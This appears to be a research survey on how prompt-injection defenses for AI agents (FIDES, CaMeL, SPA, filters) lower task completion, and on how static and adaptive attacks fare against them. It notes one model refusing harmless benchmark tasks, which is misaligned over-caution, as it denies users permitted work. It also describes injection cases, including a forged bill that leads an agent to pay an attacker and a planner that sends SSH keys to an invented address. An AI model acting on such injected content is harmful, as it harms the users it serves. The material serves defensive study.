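Split designs and FIDES require the model to pass along information by name without reading it. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names, which delayed tasks or made them fail. Such mistakes can also create security problems. Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested PFI, a defense that hides untrusted text from the planner, on a request to send a list of SSH keys (credentials for logging in to remote computers) to Alice Miller. The planner could see only placeholders for the email addresses. Even with no attacker involved, it invented an address instead of using a placeholder, and sent the keys there.

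With information-flow control, the model also has to avoid untrusted data it doesn't need. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel to use, but GPT-4o requested a list of all channels anyway. Outsiders could influence the channel names, so the request made the conversation untrusted and restricted what the agent could do next. For an ordinary agent, the same request would have wasted a few seconds. The planning models in these tests weren't told the labels or policies, and Costa and colleagues expect planners that know them to cause fewer violations.

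### Two parts of the utility cost

A better model can improve at all four skills, but it cannot complete a task that the rules forbid. To separate the two kinds of loss, let U₀ be clean utility without the defense, Ud clean utility with it, and U∗ the score a perfect planner would get under the same rules. Then:

**U₀ − Ud = (U₀ − U∗) + (U∗ − Ud)**

The first part is the gap between the undefended agent's score and the best score the rules allow. The second is the gap between that best score and the defended agent's score, which a better planner could close. The invented numbers below are for a defense whose rules permit 60% of tasks.

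| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility without the defense (U₀) | 90% | 60% |
| Perfect planner under the rules (U∗) | 60% | 60% |
| Clean utility with the defense (Ud) | 60% | 30% |
| Utility cost | 30 points | 30 points |
| First part (U₀ − U∗) | 30 points | 0 points |
| Second part (U∗ − Ud) | 0 points | 30 points |

Both models lose 30 points. The stronger model already does everything the rules permit, so it can improve only if the rules change. The weaker model could double its score under the same rules by planning better.

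The rules may forbid some of the tasks that the weaker model completed without the defense, even though its column shows a zero. The formula compares total scores, and only a task-by-task count could show how many of the lost tasks were forbidden.

Under the same formula, a nearly perfect model would complete almost every task without the defense and almost every permitted task with it, so the defense would lower its utility by close to 100 − U∗, or 40 points in this example. Greater capability cannot shrink this loss below the share of tasks that the architecture's rules forbid. The loss can even grow as a model improves, if it gets better at forbidden tasks faster than at working under the defense.

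### The ceiling for FIDES

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand into three classes, which makes it possible to estimate U∗ for FIDES. A task is data independent if a fixed sequence of tool calls and a fixed reply solve it whatever the emails, files or accounts contain, as with forwarding three emails. In the second class, the sequence is still fixed, but a model has to extract or summarize something along the way. In the third class, data-dependent tasks, the right sequence of calls changes with the data, as in the meeting task.

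Under the policies tested, a perfect planner should complete every task in the first two classes, so adding those classes together gives the maximum score for each of AgentDojo's four settings. The last two columns show FIDES's scores with its policies on, using GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

| Setting | Fixed calls | Fixed calls plus quarantined model | Ceiling | GPT-4o | o1 |
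|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

These percentages correspond to 77 of the 97 tasks, or about 79%. The ceiling is lowest in banking and Slack because many of their tasks require the agent to read something and then act on it. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent must follow instructions in a file. Opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policies allow money transfers and password changes only in a trusted conversation. The email policy is looser and lets an agent send a message from an untrusted conversation if the recipients are entitled to read the contents and the message has no untrusted links.

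An ordinary agent with GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, and FIDES lowered that by 46.3 percentage points. The ceiling on task completion under FIDES accounts for 42.6 of those points, and the model's shortfall below that ceiling accounts for the other 3.7. Switching to o1 closed the shortfall, but FIDES with o1 still scored 40 points lower than an ordinary agent using the same model.

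On travel tasks, FIDES lowered GPT-4o's score by 29 points, from 70.0% to 41.0%. The formula gives −20 for the first part and 49 for the second. The first part is negative because GPT-4o was already 20 points below the ceiling without any defense, so FIDES did not cause 20 of the 49 points. The remaining 29 probably reflect difficulty with the design, not the policies, since an ordinary agent with GPT-4o completed 73.0% of travel tasks under the same policies, which allow many of the travel tools to run in an untrusted conversation. Costa and colleagues blame GPT-4o's trouble with using variables correctly. With o1, the score under FIDES was 27 points higher than with GPT-4o.

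The ceiling is an estimate, since agents sometimes complete tasks that the policies should block. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any descriptions, so the conversation stayed trusted. In another task, the correct response is to do nothing, so an agent can pass by failing to find the information it needs. Although o1's average banking score equals the ceiling, it may therefore not have completed exactly the permitted tasks.

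The ceiling also depends on how the developer labels data. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked every instance of a data type as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targets that type. If one attack uses the body of an email, every email body is untrusted, including those from the user's colleagues. More precise labels would raise the ceiling, and so would the true-or-false answers they left out. The meeting task is of a kind that their test policies should generally block, but the full FIDES design can complete it.

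### Rejected plans in SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measures more directly how much rules reduce an agent's performance, because it tests the same planner with the rules on and off. The system is built for agents that keep information from one request to the next. The planning model writes one complete plan in a small special-purpose language. Before any tool runs, software traces how data would move through the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a rule. The software doesn't tell the planning model why a plan failed or let it try again, so an attacker cannot use repeated revisions to find a plan that passes.

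Each tool has a minimum level of trust for its inputs, and a value is only as trustworthy as the least trusted thing it depends on. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too. A step that runs only if some condition holds also depends on the data in that condition. If the calendar tool required trusted input, the plan for the meeting task would break the rules twice, because both the event's details and the decision to create it depend on an untrusted email.

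With GPT-5.4 nano as the planning model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without these checks and 29.0% with them. These averages give more weight to settings with more attack cases. Counting each task once, SPA completed 51 of the 97 tasks without the checks and 27 with them. The model, the planning language and the separation from outside text were the same in both conditions, so the 24-point loss comes mainly from the checks. It doesn't include any further loss that SPA's other restrictions cause compared with an ordinary agent.

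The share of runs, including those under attack, that reached the execution stage fell from about 81% to 37%. The checks rejected about 53%. Rejections outnumber lost tasks because many of the rejected plans would have failed anyway. Most rejections occurred because a plan passed a tool's untrusted output to another tool that required more trusted input.

Girrens and Wang describe this tradeoff as inherent to strict protection of this kind, since many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. This is true of tasks like the earlier bill payment, where the account number exists only in the bill. But the tradeoff may not explain every rejection. In some cases a better planner might have avoided untrusted data, as the needless request for Slack channels suggests. The 24 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the loss the rules caused for this model than to an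 exact figure.

Keeping outside text away from the planning model stopped almost all of the fixed attacks in this test. Adding the checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 4 of 949, all in banking, to none. The checks matter more when an attacker keeps the plan's steps but changes a value used in them, such as an account number, which the attacks in this test rarely did.

SPA also has a mode that hides the descriptions of the installed tools from the planning model, in case an attacker has tampered with them. The model invents tools based on the request and plans with those, and the software tries to match them with real ones. Task completion fell to 14.1% even without the checks, mainly because matching failed in about three-quarters of runs. No rule forbade those tasks, so better matching could recover many of them.

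### Tracing failures to their cause

Ma, Xiao and colleagues avoided some of the uncertainty in comparing totals by examining individual failures under ROPE. Of 411 tasks run without an attack, 215 failed. ROPE had not blocked anything in 119 of these, and 100 of those 119 also failed without the defense. Attributing all 215 failures to ROPE would therefore have greatly overstated how many it caused.

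ROPE had blocked at least one action in the other 96 failures. In 83 of them, the value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. One user asked the agent to get an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to its instructions. The agent found the bill and requested the right payment, but the payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

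Another ten failures occurred because the agent reworded something, such as an event title, so it no longer matched the trusted text. A more careful model could avoid many of these by copying the original. In the last three, the model that set the rules chose a stricter rule than the task needed.

About 86% of the failures in which ROPE blocked an action came from the rules themselves, so a more capable agent would have met the same refusals. Ma, Xiao and colleagues suggest that platforms could help by providing better evidence of where information came from. If the electricity company signed its bills and the user had authorized the agent to pay that company, a defense could accept the account number without trusting everything else on the page.

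## What architectures cost on weaker and stronger models

An architecture that demands more skill should reduce weaker models' utility more. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore expected CaMeL to reduce utility less as models get better at planning and writing code. The evidence only partly supports this. Stronger models usually keep more of their utility when security policies are off, but the strongest model can lose the most when policies are on, because it was completing more of the tasks that the policies forbid.

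### FIDES with GPT-4o and o1

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, averaging five runs for each of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. In one comparison, they switched off the policy checks, so the remaining drop in score came from FIDES's more complicated way of working, with hidden variables and a quarantined model. FIDES scored 23.7 percentage points below the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points below it with o1.

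o1 lost less performance than GPT-4o under FIDES, although the two models were about equally good at these tasks in an ordinary agent. GPT-4o averaged 84.3% in an ordinary agent and 60.6% with FIDES. o1 averaged 17 points more than GPT-4o with FIDES, and this was 6.3 points below its score in an ordinary agent, which was therefore also about 84%. Clean utility, the usual measure of capability in these studies, would not have predicted which model worked better with FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on the same software, similarly reports that models like GPT-4o complete more tasks in an ordinary agent, but reasoning models work better with the split design and information-flow control.

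GPT-4o could use the quarantined model correctly but did so inconsistently. Costa and colleagues had tuned the instructions by hand for GPT-4o and reused them unchanged for o1, so poorly matched instructions don't explain the inconsistency. If anything, o1's advantage would have been larger with instructions tuned for it.

Turning on the policy checks lowered FIDES's task completion by a further 10.5 points with GPT-4o and about 17 points with o1. The drop was larger with o1 because o1, the better planner, had been completing more of the tasks that the policies forbid. Its total loss was still smaller, at about 23 points compared with 34 for GPT-4o. FIDES completes more tasks without the checks but is less secure. In tests with GPT-4o, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without the checks, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with the checks on.

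### CaMeL without policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five newer models on two benchmarks, AssetOpsBench and MultiAgentDojo. In AssetOpsBench, a central agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four specialist agents, and a language model grades the result. The researchers removed 29 of the 141 tasks because the data they required did not exist. MultiAgentDojo uses AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In each test, the same model filled every role.

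The evaluation of CaMeL used no security policies, because the results would have depended on the choice of policies. CaMeL could therefore reduce utility only by making the model write its program in advance.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, without → with CaMeL | Utility cost | Retained | MultiAgentDojo, without → with CaMeL | Utility cost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 21.4 | 76% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 15.5 | 78% |
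| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 5.4 | 94% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 13.4 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 16.9 | 79% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 40.3 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 20.5 | 73% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 34.0 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 43.8 | 32% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 14.4 | 48% |

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, while the other three lost about 27. Most of that difference comes from Flash Lite, which lost two-thirds of its utility. The other two weaker models lost an average of 18.7 points. Fable 5 had the highest score without CaMeL but lost more than either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points, so the order of these three losses could be due to chance. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the trend as non-monotonic,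 meaning that the loss does not shrink with every increase in capability.

Some AssetOpsBench failures show why committing to a program early is risky. When a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. An ordinary agent could notice this and ask again, but the central agent had already written its program, which could continue with the wrong data.

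In MultiAgentDojo, whether CaMeL hurts weaker models more depends on the measure. In points, Flash Lite lost about as much as GPT-5.5, and GPT-4.1 lost the most. But Flash Lite completed only 27 tasks without CaMeL and lost 14 of them with it, while GPT-5.5 lost 13 of 84. The two strongest models retained roughly four-fifths of their utility, and the other three retained about half.

Fable 5 refused some of the harmless tasks, so its figures need adjusting. Over all 97 tasks, it completed 67 without CaMeL and 52 with it. On the 45 it did not refuse, it completed 41 without CaMeL and 38 with it. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, the refused tasks account for 12 of the 15 it lost. CaMeL itself may therefore lower this model's completion rate by well under 15.5 points, but 45 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and they may have been easier than the rest.

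A stricter version of CaMeL keeps tool results hidden when one agent passes them to another. On MultiAgentDojo, it lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 by another 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by another 15, but GPT-5.5 by only seven and Fable 5 by one. The added restriction therefore widened the gap between the strongest models and the middle ones. The strongest models are also newer, so their advantage may come from recent training in coding and tool use rather than from general capability.

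### CaMeL with policies

The pattern changes when security policies are on. As part of AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, using its original code and security policies. They ran each configuration once on AgentDojo's 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks. They left out the workspace tasks because long documents caused agents to complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's in just over half of the cases. Costa and colleagues estimated that FIDES's rules forbid very few workspace tasks, so leaving them out may make CaMeL appear to reduce task completion more than it would on the whole benchmark.

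| Model | Clean utility without a defense | With CaMeL | Utility cost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 50.9 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 24.6 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 29.8 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 40.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 35.1 | 44% |

DeepSeek-v4-Flash performed best without a defense and lost the most points under CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest retained utility, though only a few tasks separate it from DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek ranked third in utility under CaMeL, ahead of both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini did best on all three measures, but it was only second-best without a defense. These five models therefore give little support to the claim that weaker models lose more utility, or to the claim that stronger models do.

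The totals combine two different patterns, which become visible when the percentages are turned back into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Banking (16 tasks) | Slack (21 tasks) | Travel (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 15 → 6 | 20 → 4 | 16 → 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 → 7 | 20 → 9 | 14 → 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 7 | 20 → 5 | 11 → 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 → 7 | 16 → 6 | 13 → 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 6 | 17 → 5 | 12 → 5 |

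In banking, every model ended up completing six or seven tasks, whether it started at seven or 15. This is consistent with a ceiling imposed by the rules. DeepSeek lost nine tasks and Gemini lost one, mainly because DeepSeek had completed many more to begin with. Costa and colleagues also found a low ceiling in banking for FIDES.

Under CaMeL, the models share no common ceiling on travel tasks. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku completed as many tasks with CaMeL as without a defense, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 13 to two. CaMeL's policies can't explain that low score, because they allowed another model to complete 14 of these tasks. The difference must come mostly from how well each model works within CaMeL. Clean utility is a poor guide to that, since Haiku completed the fewest travel tasks without a defense but matched that score with CaMeL.

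An architecture's policies and its planner can each reduce performance, and much of the disagreement between the studies comes from which of these effects they measured. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies, so they mostly measured the effect of the planner's skill, while Ma and colleagues kept the policies on and measured both effects.

### Filters and lighter architectures

Filters offer a useful comparison because they only change the text the model reads and don't require it to plan ahead or write code. If stronger models lose many points with a filter, the loss must have some cause other than a demanding design. The table gives clean utility in the AutoDojo tests.

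| Model | No defense | PIGuard | ProtectAI | DataFilter | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 50.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 64.9% | 63.2% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 59.6% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

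PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that delete any sentence they flag as an injection. PIGuard lowered DeepSeek's score by 43.9 points, but GPT-4o-mini's and Haiku's by only 22.8 each. With PIGuard, four of the five models scored between 44% and 47%, down from between 67% and 90% without it. Even a capable model cannot recover an account number that a filter has deleted. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, also scored 89.5% without a defense, and PIGuard lowered its score by 35.1 points.

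DataFilter reduced utility far less, by at most 5.3 points on any model. It is a language model that reads the user's request along with the text it is cleaning, which gives it a better chance of keeping what the task needs. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar contrast on newly generated test cases. Utility was 40% with a classifier and 90% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections. Both had an attack success rate of 7.5%. CaMeL had a lower attack success rate (2.5%) but also lower utility (27.5%). A filter that preserves utility can still miss attacks. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about a third of the time against DataFilter.

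Progent also reduced task completion modestly on these tasks, by between 3.5 points for the two GPT models and 10.5 for DeepSeek. ROPE reduced it by 3.5 points for Gemini and 15.8 for DeepSeek. DRIFT's effect was more erratic, since DeepSeek's completion rate fell by 29.8 points but Gemini completed two more tasks with DRIFT than without it, a difference that could easily disappear in a second run.

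These figures may overstate how well Progent and DRIFT work on weak models, because Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rules for both defenses regardless of which model ran the agent. A weak model writing its own rules might write worse ones.

The type of task can matter more than the model. Progent lowered utility by only a few points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, where agents have to revise their plans, it cut utility from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, their utility was 43.3% and 25.0%. In the *INFUSE* tests, a version of Progent adapted to command-line agents removed 64% to 75% of the original utility on three of the four models for which utility was reported.

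Combining light defenses can work well or very badly. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), one pair left clean utility at 77.5% and used 0.6 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an undefended agent. But a stack of four defenses left clean utility at only 5.0%. CaMeL reached 30.0% clean utility and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Fifteen open-weight models

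*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Thirteen of the models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model filled every role in a defense, including writing the defense's programs and rules, and ran with its reasoning switched off. CaMeL, with its policies on, lowered average clean utility from 59.4% to 24.9%.

| Model | Without a defense | With CaMeL | Utility cost | Retained |
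|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5% | 10.3% | 7.2 | 59% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 38.1% | 18.6% | 19.5 | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 36.1 | 45% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 75.3% | 9.3% | 66.0 | 12% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 81.4% | 53.6% | 27.8 | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90.7% | 42.3% | 48.4 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 32.0% | 61.8 | 34% |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between clean utility without a defense and the points lost to CaMeL is 0.87, so the better models lost far more. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that completes 17.5% of tasks cannot lose 60 points. Retained utility, the share a model keeps, avoids that problem, and its correlation with undefended utility is about −0.5. Chance errors in the undefended score push this correlation downward, so it is weak evidence that better models keep a smaller share, but it gives no support to the claim that they keep a larger one.

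Better models still got more done under CaMeL, but a model that scored ten points higher on utility without defenses scored, on average, fewer than three points higher with CaMeL.

### Coding skill and compatibility

Granite collapsed because it returned no code at all in 68% of its runs, which left CaMeL without a working program. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of cases ended with a program that could not run. The errors involved format, syntax and CaMeL's restricted version of Python, and they remained after up to ten rounds of repair.

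How well a model writes these programs depends partly on its capability. Within the Gemma-4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, and retained utility rose from 49% to 66%. But in the Qwen3 family, retained utility fell as the models grew, from 59% at 1.7 billion parameters to 45% at 32 billion. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between capability and how often a model's programs or rules failed. A model that is good at calling tools one at a time can still be bad at writing a program that calls them.

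Some failures may be due more to software than to the models. DRIFT's original code removed the first and last characters of each tool call, which were supposed to be brackets. Small models often leave the brackets out, so the code damaged their calls and the agent did nothing. Xu and colleagues fixed this, but four models still completed fewer than 10% of tasks with DRIFT, including two that completed over 70% without it. Qwen3 8B improved from 47.4% without DRIFT to 53.6% with it. Such a large difference between models of similar size suggests that some are still incompatible with DRIFT's instructions or formats.

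Missing descriptions of what each tool returns are less likely to explain CaMeL's high costs. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions and note that CaMeL's developers had done the same. The AutoDojo and CapLite tests used the developers' code, which probably includes the descriptions.

### Measuring the cost of one rule

Xu and colleagues also built CapLite, a defense in which the planning model lists every action that would change something, such as a payment, before it sees any tool results. Ordinary software then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other sensitive detail. The model does not have to write rules or code. CapLite averaged 28.1% clean utility, slightly above CaMeL, and none of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded.

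To measure how much the check on sensitive details lowers utility, the researchers removed it and reran eight of the models. Clean utility rose by 5.6 points on average. It rose by about 11 points for Gemma-4 12B and Qwen3 32B, the two that performed best without a defense. It did not change for Llama 3.1 8B and fell by one point for Qwen3 1.7B. The weakest models rarely got far enough for the check to matter. This comparison is the most direct evidence that a rule lowers utility more for capable models, because everything else in the design stayed nearly the same.

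The 15 models failed 1,046 ordinary tasks under CapLite, and Xu and colleagues attributed 43% of these failures to plans with wrong or missing actions. Only 8% occurred mainly because the software needed the user to confirm a detail, which the test counted as a failure. (The count is approximate because it compared only the names of the planned actions, not their details.) Relaxing the rules would therefore help these small models less than improving their plans would. But CapLite's design causes some of the bad plans, because a plan cannot repeat a step for each item in a list or choose between actions after reading the data.

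### Pairing a strong planner with a weaker reader

A split design can use a different model for each role. If weak models struggle mainly with planning, a developer can pay for a capable model to plan and use a cheap one for the rest.

*IPIGuard* (2025) tested different planner models in a defense that plans a network of tool calls before the agent reads any results. Clean utility was 35.05% when the small model Qwen2.5-7B both planned the calls and carried them out, and 51.55% when OpenAI's o4-mini planned them and Qwen carried them out. A better planner added little to the cost because planning typically used only about a fifth of the tokens. In another pairing, replacing GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini as the planner raised the cost of the test from $6.73 to $7.99 and utility under attack from 57.07% to 64.39%.

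The reverse arrangement works less well. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents that divide work between a planner and an executor, reports utility of about 30% when Gemini 2.0 Flash planned and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash executed. Utility was around 50% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and Gemini 2.0 Flash executed. These figures are indirect evidence about split designs, because an executor does more than a quarantined model, which only reads.

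Two smaller studies had similar results. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a system that plans how an agent may use private data, found that GPT-5.4-mini explored too little and produced poor plans. Gemini 3 Flash did the planning for the example tasks instead, and GPT-5.4-mini carried out its plans well. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), GPT-5 wrote longer and more reliable plans than the other planners and completed more tasks. That comparison used only 20 tasks, too few to rank planners in general.

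How much a developer saves depends on how often the planner runs. In the same computer-use system, planning and related labeling took 42% of the tokens in a pairing with Claude Sonnet 5 and 64% in one with Kimi K2.5, compared with a fifth in IPIGuard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise reports that the planner accounted for most of the cost of CaMeL's basic form, in which the model that looked at the screen ran locally and added no cost. The total was $5.40 for 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each.

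A strong planner can recover only the performance lost to poor planning. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, five quite different models each completed six or seven out of 16, so replacing the planner would probably help little unless the developer also changed the policies.

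## Whether a resistant model still needs an architecture around it

An architecture can take away much of an agent's usefulness, so a developer whose model already resists almost every injection might reasonably leave it out. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The best models' measured attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero.
2. Real attackers would do no better than the attackers in the tests.
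3. The remaining attacks would do less harm than the architecture would by reducing the agent's usefulness.

The argument doesn't require a perfectly secure model, so it survives the objection that some attack will eventually succeed.

### How close to zero the rates are

The best evidence for near-zero attack success rates comes from Anthropic's tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of browser attacks on the same model succeeded, so the model alone probably doesn't account for the zero rate.

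Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results with and without added safeguards. On the company's original test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the safeguards. Anthropic then retired that test and obtained stronger attacks from professional testers. Of the new attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. With two safeguards added, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. One safeguard scans web content and warns the model about likely injections. The other blocks any action that doesn't match the user's request.

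Checking actions in this way is part of what an architectural defense does, although this check is a trained classifier that an attacker might also fool. Anthropic's lowest rates on the harder test therefore come from resistant models with protection around them, so these results are weak grounds for removing the protection.

A low attack success rate can also become outdated. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the company's improved browser safeguards. On the newer test, 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the strongest safeguards available that November. The older run had reasoning switched off, but stronger attacks are the most likely reason for the increase.

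The rates can be much higher outside Anthropic's tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks. The ASR was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, and 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor (a security company, not the filter of the same name) has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. The margins of error are also wide, at 4.2 points either way for Opus 5. Even so, the premise that rates are near zero holds only for some models in some tests.

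### Attackers who adapt

The AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues show how much a static test can miss. Their automated attacker has six rounds to revise each injection, without information about which defense the agent uses. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, over 389 attack cases.

| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
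| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could go back to the static text whenever it worked better.

PIGuard and CaMeL both had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero in the static test, but only CaMeL stayed at zero under adaptive attacks. In one bill-payment task, PIGuard removed most of the static injection but let an altered bill through because nothing in the bill was worded as a command, and the agent paid the attacker. Across all five models in the study, CaMeL's adaptive ASR never exceeded 1.8%, and every attack that succeeded against it was on a travel task.

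These tests also offer some support for relying on a resistant model. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, adapting the attack raised the ASR only from 0.3% to 1.8% (from one case to seven), which is no higher than CaMeL's highest rate. But six rounds of automated revision is a modest effort, and participants in the Gray Swan competition successfully attacked the more resistant Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

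In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers far more resources, including ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defense. They broke 12 published defenses, most of them with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, although most of the original studies had reported rates near zero. Against Meta-SecAlign, the ASR on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

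These results show that a determined attacker can break the defenses. They don't measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Some of the 12 defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safety rules, and none is an architecture like CaMeL.

The result for Meta-SecAlign may not apply to the newest commercial models either. Meta-SecAlign trains on prepared examples, and Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier research on image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks adapted as it went on. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red does use adapting attacks, but the image research supports robustness only to the kinds of attack used in training.

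Low success rates for static attacks can be misleading for recent models too. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B on a benchmark of agents that use tools. Static attacks succeeded in 0% to 3.6% of cases, and adaptive attacks in 33% to 90%. A developer who had run only the static test would have thought these four were among the most resistant models, but none of them is.

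The same study's results suggest why restricting an agent's actions can be a more robust defense. On AgentDojo, static attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 32.9% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time. With a filter that limited which tools the agent could use, both succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Rewriting an injection doesn't help if the agent lacks the tool the attacker needs, though some attacks need only the tools for the user's own task.

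Real attackers usually know less about the agent's conversation than the Gray Swan contestants did, and, unlike test attackers, they can be exposed by failed attempts. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks and a defender might notice the early attempts. However, Dziemian and colleagues did not test attacks that develop over several turns, so their results don't set an upper limit for those.

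A static test clearly doesn't justify assuming that real attackers would do no better than the test attackers. The assumption is more plausible for models that developers trained and tested against attackers that adapt, but the rise in Opus 4.5's attack success rate shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

### The attacker's own capability

Attackers can use capable models too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied this with jailbreaks, not injections, in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack other models, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets.

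The researchers found that success depended on the gap between the two models' MMLU-Pro scores. Their typical trend is:

**logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79**

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches percentages near 0% and 100% so that a straight line fits better. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked.

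The formula predicts an ASR of 31% when the attacker and target have the same score, and 5% when the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%. If attackers later obtain a model that also scores 85%, the predicted ASR against the same target rises from 5% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

The trend could also favor defenders, since Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Safety training can matter more than the capability gap. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than expected from the trend, although some of them were also known for refusing harmless requests.

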